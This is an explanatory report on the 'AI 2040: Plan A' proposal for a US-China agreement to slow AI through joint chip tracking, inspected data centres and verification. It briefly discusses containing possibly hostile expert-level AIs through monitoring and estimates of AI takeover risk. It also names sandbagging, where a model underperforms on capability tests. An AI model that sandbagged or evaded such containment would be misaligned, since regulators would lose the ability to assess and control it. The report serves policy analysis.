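# Plan A: the proposal to slow AI through joint US-China monitoring of chips, and the economic growth it assumes

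## What Plan A proposes

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow the development of artificial intelligence by agreement. The two governments would jointly track the specialised chips that run advanced AI, confine them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. The plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, from around 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026 under the full title "AI 2040: Plan A", presents the proposal as a year-by-year story running from 2027 to 2040. More than a dozen supplements work out the details. The AI Futures Project is a US research nonprofit previously known mainly for its forecasts.

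The six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the text and its supplements, notes that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Dean led the research on verification and the economic modelling, and Halstead led the modelling of secret AI projects. Press coverage tends to mention Kokotajlo first; he is the organisation's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote some passages but is not a co-author. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), in which he speaks only for himself, explains the deal more briefly than the scenario does.

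The same group had published "AI 2027" in April 2025. That scenario forecast that AI would take over AI research in 2027 and that superintelligence would follow within the year, and it ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is the group's proposal for what governments should do instead, which "AI 2027" did not set out. The group also holds that most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and wanted to put its own proposal through it first.

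### What the authors recommend and what they predict

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors do not expect the two governments to adopt it, but they do predict what would happen if the governments did. Economic growth of about 50 percent in 2032 is therefore a forecast conditional on a deal, but the signing of that deal in 2029 is not a forecast. Alexander adds that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, which includes cheating when that benefits it.

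The authors recommend Plan A but think it is unlikely to happen. In the supplement that Hamamoto read in October, five of them put the chance of something like it happening at between 3 and 15 percent. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from late July, gives 5 to 20 percent. A Semafor columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders setting greed aside, and asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity might sell it better than fear. Kokotajlo said the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

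### Compute, algorithms and the intelligence explosion

AI companies build and run their systems on chips designed to do vast numbers of calculations at once. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Because chips differ in speed, Plan A measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. In the scenario, 10,000 H100-equivalents cost about $100 million when the deal begins. Within a year, 2,800 H100-equivalents make up 0.001 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 280 million.

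Companies use compute both to train AI models and to run them, and Plan A restricts training far more tightly. In training, a company feeds a model huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

AI can become more capable through more chips or through better methods, which let the same compute produce a stronger model. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents a forecasting model in which effective compute equals C × S, where C is compute and S is the efficiency of the methods. If a company doubles its compute and its researchers make the methods four times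 as efficient, its effective compute rises eightfold.

In the same model, AI progress might feed on itself. Research output equals (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ, where L is human labour, C is compute, f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI itself performs, and the exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute count. The term L / (1 − f) is twice the human labour when f is 0.5, ten times when f is 0.9, and a hundred times when f is 0.99, because people can concentrate on the few tasks that remain. More research output makes the methods more efficient, which raises effective compute, which raises f again. A further term makes each improvement harder to find than the last, so the loop accelerates only if automation outpaces that growing difficulty. If it does, the result is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress that feeds on itself once AI systems do most AI research. Transformer's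 *When AI starts writing itself* cites researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that perhaps only some dozens of top researchers drive the biggest advances today, and notes that a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matched them.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 follow-up from the AI Futures Project, defines two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI that fully automates coding, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The paper places superintelligence well above the second milestone, though the definition of that milestone sounds much like superintelligence. In its scenario of an unrestrained race, AI software research runs at 250 times its present speed when Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives, and at 10,000 times when superintelligence arrives a few months later.

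### The calendar from 2029 to 2040

In the scenario, current trends mostly continue through 2027 and 2028. AI agents grow more capable, and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 US presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. The first year's measures are crude. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each government sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training stops, though existing models keep running. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the group, called the Consortium.

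Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and the intelligence explosion would have followed. The project's announcement dates the resulting superintelligence to 2030, and the scenario's appendix dates it to early 2031. The scenario uses 2030 because Larsen, one of its authors, thought when the work began that there was a roughly even chance of events moving that fast. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, and in the July interview his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

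Under the deal, training resumes in 2030, now in the open. Companies scale up their models quickly through the early 2030s, within limits that the governments raise together. In 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field, the Consortium stops the scaling. It then sets vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. By 2040 the regulators judge the AIs trustworthy, and the governments begin to give them powers that humans could not take back. In Alexander's account, these include the final say over nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. A careful scale-up to superintelligence then begins.

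The 2040 date for the intelligence explosion is flexible. Astral Codex Ten says the date was chosen for "narrative flow" and that humanity should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it. 80,000 Hours likewise reports that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The August follow-up also relaxes the order of the opening steps, suggesting that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and then expand the rules into an international agreement.

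### The terms of the deal

Neither government has to trust the other, since the terms are meant to hold even if each side tries to cheat. In order, they are:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, so that the few firms able to make them sell only to licensed customers.
2. The two countries count the chips that already exist and establish where they are. Alexander gives 98.5 percent as the share they could find.
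3. Old and new chips go into monitored data centres, licensed sites that the scheme calls "whitesites" and that auditors from both countries may enter.
4. The two governments set a capability ceiling, the most capable AI that anyone may build at a given time, and raise it together.
5. Companies make their AI research public.

The first three terms are meant to make the capability ceiling enforceable. Both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, and people everywhere may use the AIs built beneath it. Each country regulates its own companies and the others verify the result, so no world regulator sets rules for individual firms. The guiding principle is to slow down whenever that is necessary for high confidence in safety. As they raise the ceiling, the governments favor larger data centres over cleverer algorithms, reasoning that an operator can switch off a data centre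 but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

Alexander gives two reasons for capping AI at the level of top experts. First, AIs at that level would be similar enough to present ones that today's imperfect alignment methods might still mostly work. Second, if those methods fail, guards and engineers can still contain the AIs, because the data centres' outgoing connections are so narrow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and because AIs from rival companies and countries monitor everything the models do. Neither reason would hold for a superintelligence. The argument therefore depends on containment working against billions of expert-level AIs, some of which may be hostile. In the scenario, safety cases of this kind start to reach their limits after 2035.

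Public research means, in Kokotajlo's words to Axios, "everything but the model weights". The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that if a researcher at a company can see training code or a model design, everyone else can too. Rival firms and outside auditors can then raise the alarm about a dangerous practice, and governments can negotiate a ban on it. Plan A also relies on openness to slow progress. Weights stay secret because a hidden project that obtained a strong enough model could start its own intelligence explosion, and because anybody can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Customers' conversations with AI systems also stay private.

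Under Plan A, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models and sell them to businesses, without being nationalised. They must do this inside monitored data centres and under the ceiling, and their methods become public. Plan A predicts that public methods and a limited pace will allow dozens of companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders.

### Why the delay is not longer

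Plan A defends a delay of only ten years, despite the danger of superintelligence, by arguing that waiting has dangers too, the greatest being that the deal collapses. Alexander points to arms control agreements. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before the last of them lapsed in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. These precedents vary too much to show whether an AI agreement would survive the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, but they are evidence against a plan that needs one to last fifty.

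Another danger is that a government could withhold a small share of its chips and train AI in secret. The authors calculate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also improve every year. AI that now takes a data centre the size of a town to train may one day need only the equipment of a university department, and once that is true of dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every machine able to train it. Governments could delay this further only through intrusive controls or a general economic slowdown, which the authors would rather avoid. Alexander's estimates run from a little over a decade for a hidden project to succeed to a few decades for ordinary hardware to be enough, and 2040 is at the cautious end of that range.

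### Plans B, C, D and S

Plan A is so named to distinguish it from four other courses open to a US president in 2029. The table defines each of them and gives estimates from one of the plan's supplements, as Hamamoto reports them. The two middle columns show Lifland's medians, though he says he has little confidence in them beyond the ranking. The last column shows the range across five authors.

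| Plan | What it means | Time from automated coding to AI able to seize control | Chance of avoiding such a takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified slowdown agreed with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's AI projects and spend the longer lead on safety | about 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | The leading US company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
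| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halt the development of more capable AI for at least several years | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

The labels have changed slightly over time. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post on the project's blog, Marsh used "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B and did not include a Plan S. The 2026 scenario uses "burn the lead" for Plan C instead.

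Plan S, a halt to AI development, is the alternative the authors take most seriously. In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's two reasons for preferring Plan S, which are an expectation that a US-China deal would last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety research. The authors expect even a well-run halt to give way to another race within a decade or so, and they want the alignment work done before then.

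## Controlling new chips and finding existing ones

Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments start by counting chips, because they cannot limit the use of chips they cannot find. To count new chips, they need to monitor a few factories. Chips already sold are harder to count because inspectors must reconstruct several years of sales, some of them illegal.

### How a chip reaches a data centre

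An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. A designer, such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China, usually owns no factory, so it sends its design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry; Intel in the United States and SMIC in China are others. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into chips. Each processor then needs stacks of fast memory, nearly all made by two South Korean companies and one American one. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell mount the finished processors in machines, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines to cloud companies, AI developers and resellers.

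Few companies can do the hardest parts of making advanced chips. TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only one company, based in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the factories need. A newcomer could not replace either company quickly, since a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. If the US and China controlled perhaps a dozen companies, they would therefore control nearly all future compute. They could not control algorithms and model weights as tightly, because these are files that anyone can copy.

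China's own production is small next to Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, very generously assumes that Huawei produces 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would amount to about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, partly because US and allied controls on manufacturing equipment keep SMIC on an older process. But the plan can tolerate losing track of only about 1 percent of the world's compute, so even 2 percent of Nvidia's output is a lot, and Chinese factories need auditors as much as Taiwanese ones do.

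### Licensed customers and resident auditors

Auditors from both countries would check that chip designers and factories supplied only licensed customers. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this part of the plan "easy". He argues that US export licensing already does something similar, and that the deal would tighten the restrictions and make the auditing joint.

Auditors would have to verify how many chips fail as well as count those that leave the factory. Every wafer contains some defective chips, and a factory that overstates its failures can secretly sell the working chips it reported as defective. If a plant makes a million processors and 60 percent of them work, reporting 58 percent hides 20,000 good chips. Auditors would need to see the test results and watch staff destroy the rejects. They could also compare the number of finished processors with deliveries of memory, since the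 memory comes from separate firms that keep their own records.

An auditor who lives on the site would also quickly see physical links between factories that a regulator in Washington could miss. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two SMIC factories joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The factories operate as a single plant, but US export rules treat them as separate, with one on the trade blacklist for its work on advanced chips.

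Most of the known losses, though, occurred after the chips left the factory. In the smuggling cases discussed below, middlemen bought servers from ordinary suppliers and sent them to China. A licence that covered only the sale from the factory would have stopped few of these cases. The licence also has to cover the chip's path through the server maker and the cloud company to a particular building, and someone has to check afterwards that the chip is still there.

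Several critics of Plan A described such tracking as an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He recalls a Washington insider who would suggest rules that seemed obvious, and people in Silicon Valley would reply that only a world dictatorship could enforce them. The scenario's thresholds support his view where private individuals are concerned. Declarations are at first compulsory only for companies that have bought about $100 million worth of AI chips. The threshold later falls to about $18 million, still far more than the value of the chips a hobbyist or small laboratory owns.

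### Finding the chips already sold

Existing chips are counted using records of past sales. In the scenario, as Hamamoto describes it, declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and analysts from many countries compare the declarations with the suppliers' own lists. A buyer who conceals a purchase is exposed if the seller reports it, so concealment works only if the seller also hides the sale or the chips went through a middleman who kept no records.

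Within a year the threshold falls to about 2,800 H100-equivalents. At that point investigators cannot trace about 1 percent of all the compute ever sold. Most of the missing chips were either sold by smugglers who did not record their customers or retired by their owners. Satellite images then reveal data centres that hold half of the missing compute. To find the remaining 0.5 percent, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

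Satellites can help because large collections of chips need a lot of electricity and cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, and 1.5 million need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do the same work with less power, so these figures are upper limits for 2029. A government could hide its chips from satellites by spreading them across small sites. A site with 2,800 H100s would need only about 2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. But hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents this way would take more than 500 sites, each with its own staff, deliveries and network connections, so many more people would have to keep the secret.

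Most of these methods already exist. Companies keep sales records, and commercial satellites photograph construction sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections to check the location of chips could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. No agreement currently lets the US and China inspect each other's data centres.

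### Location checks built into chips

*Mechanisms to Verify* also considers a more technical way to check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai are about 3,750 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 37 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur replies to a local server in 5 milliseconds, it is not in Shanghai.

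Location checks can fail in two ways. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another machine near the server respond in the chip's place, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond. In the second case, regulators know that the chip is missing but not where to look for it. Location checks therefore work much better for monitoring new chips under licence, whose owners would have to explain a missing response, than for finding chips that disappeared years ago.

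In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software of this kind, which customers can choose to install. US export rules have required a licence for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, but they do not require location reporting after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a location check on controlled AI chips before export, and would make exporters report chips that turned up in the wrong place.

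Such a law would cover American chips sold abroad, but not Huawei's chips or American chips used in the United States. China would most want to count those used in the United States. China has also shown that it distrusts such functions when only the US government would control them. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A joint regime would need a version of these functions that engineers from both countries could take apart and test.

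### What the plan's percentages are shares of

Alexander uses the figure of 98.5 percent for two different quantities. He first writes that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, a share of the world's stock. Later he writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in monitored data centres. These claims differ greatly because China owns only a small part of the world's chips.

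The supplement "Covert AI Projects" gives a third figure. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80 percent interval, so there is about a one-in-five chance that the true amount falls outside it. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project.

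The table uses the scenario's world stock at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100-equivalents, which grows to 280 million later that year. It assumes China holds 9 percent of the stock, a share derived from the research group Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, described below.

| Estimate | Share of what | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% not located (Alexander, first use) | All AI chips in the world | 3 million |
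| 1.5% not located (Alexander, second use) | China's AI chips | 270,000 |
| 1% not traced at first (scenario) | All compute sold | 2 million |
| 0.5% still missing after the satellite search (scenario) | All compute sold | 1 million |
| 0.1–1.4% diverted by China (supplement) | All AI compute in the world | 200,000 to 2.8 million |

Alexander's first use of his figure agrees well with the supplement. If China could divert at most 1.4 percent of the world's compute, about 98.5 percent would remain accounted for, and his figure looks like a rounded version of that pessimistic estimate. His second use does not follow from the supplement. With China at 9 percent of the world total, 1.4 percent of world compute is nearly 16 percent of China's own. The United States could then account for only about 84 percent of China's chips at the pessimistic end of the interval, and about 99 percent at the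 optimistic end. If China's share of the world's chips had grown to 20 percent by 2029, the pessimistic figure would rise to 93 percent.

The discussion also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the hidden project, or 0.75 percent of the world's stock. A reply says this number doesn't account for the chance that the project is detected. It may therefore not be the midpoint of the quoted interval, which excludes diversion that the United States could prove. The post says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

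Except for the scenario's, these figures are all about Chinese cheating, but China would have to worry about American cheating too. American companies own far more chips. If they held 60 percent of the stock, 1.5 percent of their chips would be 1.8 million H100-equivalents, equal to almost a tenth of China's total. A rule that allows each side the same percentage of error would let the larger owner cheat with more chips.

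The percentages also describe only the start of the deal. By 2034 the scenario's world stock has grown to 60 billion H100-equivalents, so the 2.8 million at the top of the supplement's interval would be negligible. But if 0.01 percent of the 2034 stock leaked from factories or licensed customers, that would be six million H100-equivalents, more than double the 2.8 million. Control of new chips therefore has to become far more exact as production grows, and the published estimates of the initial count do not establish that it can.

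### What smuggling reveals about the count

Outsiders cannot currently count AI chips to within anything close to 1 percent. A dataset of AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled from public sources in 2025 captured an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, considered its own estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* so uncertain that it urged Washington to make cloud companies identify their customers. Under Plan A, inspectors would have the sellers' records and the right to enter buildings, which these researchers lacked, so the 10 to 20 percent figure reflects the limits of public sources and does not predict how complete an official count would be.

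Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is a better test, because it estimates how many chips escaped a system meant to control them. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute at the time and a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's compute, the figure in the table.

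Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first starts outside China, with a database of alleged diversions drawn from indictments and press investigations. The researchers lowered the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then raised it to account for undetected cases. They assumed that about 25 percent of diversion is detected, within a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000. The agreement between the two is encouraging, though some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

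The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier used the vendor method for 2024 alone. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and that smuggling supplied 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired, with a median of 10 percent.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and in both of them ordinary stocktaking could have raised the alarm:

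- **Supermicro.** The Justice Department charged three people with diverting huge quantities of AI servers to customers in China. Epoch AI puts the servers at $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China. According to the prosecutors, the front company that bought the servers had nowhere near the capacity to store or use them. The charges remain allegations.
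- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000, worth about 111,000 H100-equivalents, may or may not have gone to China.

Plan A would have inspectors everywhere compare chip purchases with floor space, or imports with the machines on the racks. The Megaspeed case suggests that this method works when someone has both figures, and that a count can show chips are missing long before anyone learns where they went.

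Researchers who work only from documents find much smaller amounts. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a September report from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese government procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. The procurement records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts and routed through firms without credentials. The trade data show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the average price in the procurement records, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain roughly 450 chips. The two totals add up to less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate, and Kondi writes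 that they almost certainly understate the true volume.

Some buyers made little effort to hide. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies and institutions involved in the trade. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on the army's official procurement channels. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg investigation into building projects approved by local authorities, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The 115,000 chips were only planned, and approval of the buildings does not prove that the chips arrived. The trade has continued since, and in September Ferreira (2026) reported on how Chinese firms get around the rules in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI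 chips are sold*.

Given this record, the plan's estimate for the initial count is ambitious but not absurd. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about 3 percent of the world's compute was smuggled past export controls when there were no inspectors in China and its government wasn't helping. Plan A needs to reduce that share to about 1.5 percent. Growth in total compute also helps. If every chip smuggled by the end of 2025 were still running and still hidden in 2029, the median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.3 percent of the scenario's 200 million, and the upper bound of 1.6 million would be 0.8 percent. Both shares are within the supplement's interval. If smuggling instead stayed at 3 percent of the total, there would be six million smuggled H100-equivalents by 2029, and investigators would have to find more than half of them to bring the share back within the interval.

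### Whether a joint regime would leak in the same way

The export controls failed partly for reasons that a joint regime would remove. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise them openly and the police have no reason to intervene. Under Plan A, the Chinese government would have promised to account for those chips. Demand for smuggled chips should also fall. They sell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price because buyers cannot get enough chips legally. A company that could run its chips legally in a monitored data centre would have little reason to pay that premium unless it wanted secrecy.

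*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that export controls can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to American chips. A joint regime would need Huawei's chips to enter the same register as Nvidia's, which auditors in SMIC's factories could arrange, but it would not need to hold Huawei back.

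The smuggling record is a poor guide, however, to the cheating that is most important for Plan A to prevent. Investigators have caught traders who needed customers, so they advertised, haggled and talked to journalists. A secret state programme would have only one customer and wouldn't need to advertise. It could order officials to falsify the declarations, and it could buy chips that had already passed through several hands and left no trail in American sales records. Epoch AI notes that schemes arranged wholly by the end user are harder for reporters to see. It estimates that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries, but that share could be close to zero for a government trying to deceive inspectors.

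The inspectors in the scenario also have less time than prosecutors do, about a year. Prosecutors can work backwards from one arrest to years of earlier shipments, which is why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit trades. Evidence that reached the inspectors in the third year of the deal would still be useful, but the hidden chips would have been running in the meantime.

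Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political transformation the policy depends on. This objection applies to the chip count. Nearly every advantage of the joint regime over export controls comes from China allowing entry to the buildings, access to the sales records, and auditors in the factories. If Beijing allowed these only at sites it had chosen to declare, the United States would still depend on satellites, informants and intelligence agencies to find the others, as it does now.

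Some of the work could start before any deal. The supplement's estimate assumes that a Chinese diversion effort begins one year ahead, but the grey market has been operating for several years, and each resale makes a chip harder to trace. *Suggestions For Further Work* leaves open whether governments or companies could take early steps that would make covert projects much less viable. Two obvious candidates are compulsory records of every resale and regular stocktaking at large foreign customers. The US could impose both requirements on its own exporters without waiting for China, and the Megaspeed inventory suggests that stocktaking would find tens of thousands of missing chips.

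## Checking what the chips are used for

Inspectors at a monitored data centre have to confirm that every declared chip is still there and that nobody is using them for forbidden training. They have to do this without learning the owner's secrets, because neither government would let them in otherwise.

Arms control provides a precedent for the visits. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory. They X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors could look for an object of known size and shape, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model, so chip inspectors need a way to check the computation itself.

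Confirming that the chips are present is easier than checking what they are used for. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register from the original chip count, and a random sample is enough. If the owner had removed 1 percent of a site's 100,000 chips, or swapped them for dummies, a check of 300 would find at least one missing or fake chip about 95 percent of the time. Someone also has to watch the entrances between visits. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and of the devices they touch.

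### Converting chips and days into operations

Training a model takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, so a treaty can limit training by capping the number of operations per model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, sets out a draft treaty of this kind, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10^22 and 10^24. Anything smaller would need neither. Companies have already released some models that exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

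Inspectors can calculate the size of a declared training run from four quantities:

total operations = N × P × u × (86,400 × T)

Here N is the number of chips, P is the most operations one chip can do per second, u is the utilisation (the fraction of P the chips achieve), and T is the length of the run in days, each of 86,400 seconds. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format most common in training. If a company declares a run on 1,000 H100s for 28 days (2,419,200 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the total is 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,419,200, or about 9.7 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit.

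The result depends heavily on utilisation, which is the hardest of the four to observe. If the chips really ran at 50 percent, the total would be 1.2 × 10^24 operations and the run would be illegal. The company could also run the declared job at 40 percent and use the other 10 points for a secret job of 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 24 times the level at which the draft requires monitoring. Inspectors who could verify only the chips and the dates would have to assume full utilisation, and could then approve no more than 413 chips for the same 28 days. The number format also matters because an H100 can do up to about four times as many operations per second with less precise numbers and other shortcuts.

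Scher and colleagues would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the level at which training is banned. The limit would therefore allow small experiments but prevent an unmonitored group from training a large model in any useful time.

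### A limit on training and a limit on capability

Plan A limits what a model can do, however many operations went into it. A fixed limit on operations would allow more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under a limit of 10^24 in a little over four years. Their draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Plan A keeps such research legal and makes it public, and the governments adjust what companies may build as methods change.

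A limit on capability is closer to the danger than a limit on operations, but capability is harder to measure. Inspectors would have to test each model, and a model might perform worse on a test than it could, a problem called sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists sandbagging among the open challenges for evaluation, along with aggregate models, where the trouble comes from a combination of models. Operations are much easier to count, and the count at least limits what inspectors need to worry about. A workable version of Plan A would probably use both, with operation limits as an early warning and tests to decide whether a model may be released.

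Plan A would also require more checking than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who want to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model. They argue that once such a model exists, regulators must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes more invasive measures. Plan A allows AI at the level of top human experts by 2035, so its inspectors would have to monitor inference closely for years, whereas inspectors under the treaty could concentrate mostly on training.

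### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper from RAND and other institutions, divides verification into checking what an owner declares and checking for anything the owner has left out. It describes six ways to do both, which it calls layers.

| Layer | What it measures | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into the chip | The code and data the chip runs | Anything a dishonest supplier designed the chip to conceal | Some versions are in use; secure ones may need new chips |
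| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that leaves little trace in the traffic | Needs engineering and manufacturing |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Secret work disguised as inefficiency | Needs sensors and better models of normal use |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and will report | A small, loyal team | Could start with little preparation |
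| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, cyber operations | A well-kept secret | Already operating |

Features built into the chip would give inspectors the most detail. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software. Confidential computing isolates a program from the rest of the machine and lets the chip sign a statement of what it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, reports that some AI chips already have such features and that developers have their own reasons to want them, such as protection against tampering by insiders. Anthropic, for instance, has promised a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to show which weights produced them.

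But a signature from an Nvidia chip reassures China only if China trusts Nvidia, and Beijing's complaints about the H20 suggest it does not. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. Under Cankaya's proposal, each government would treat every digital chip it did not make as untrusted, even after an inspection.

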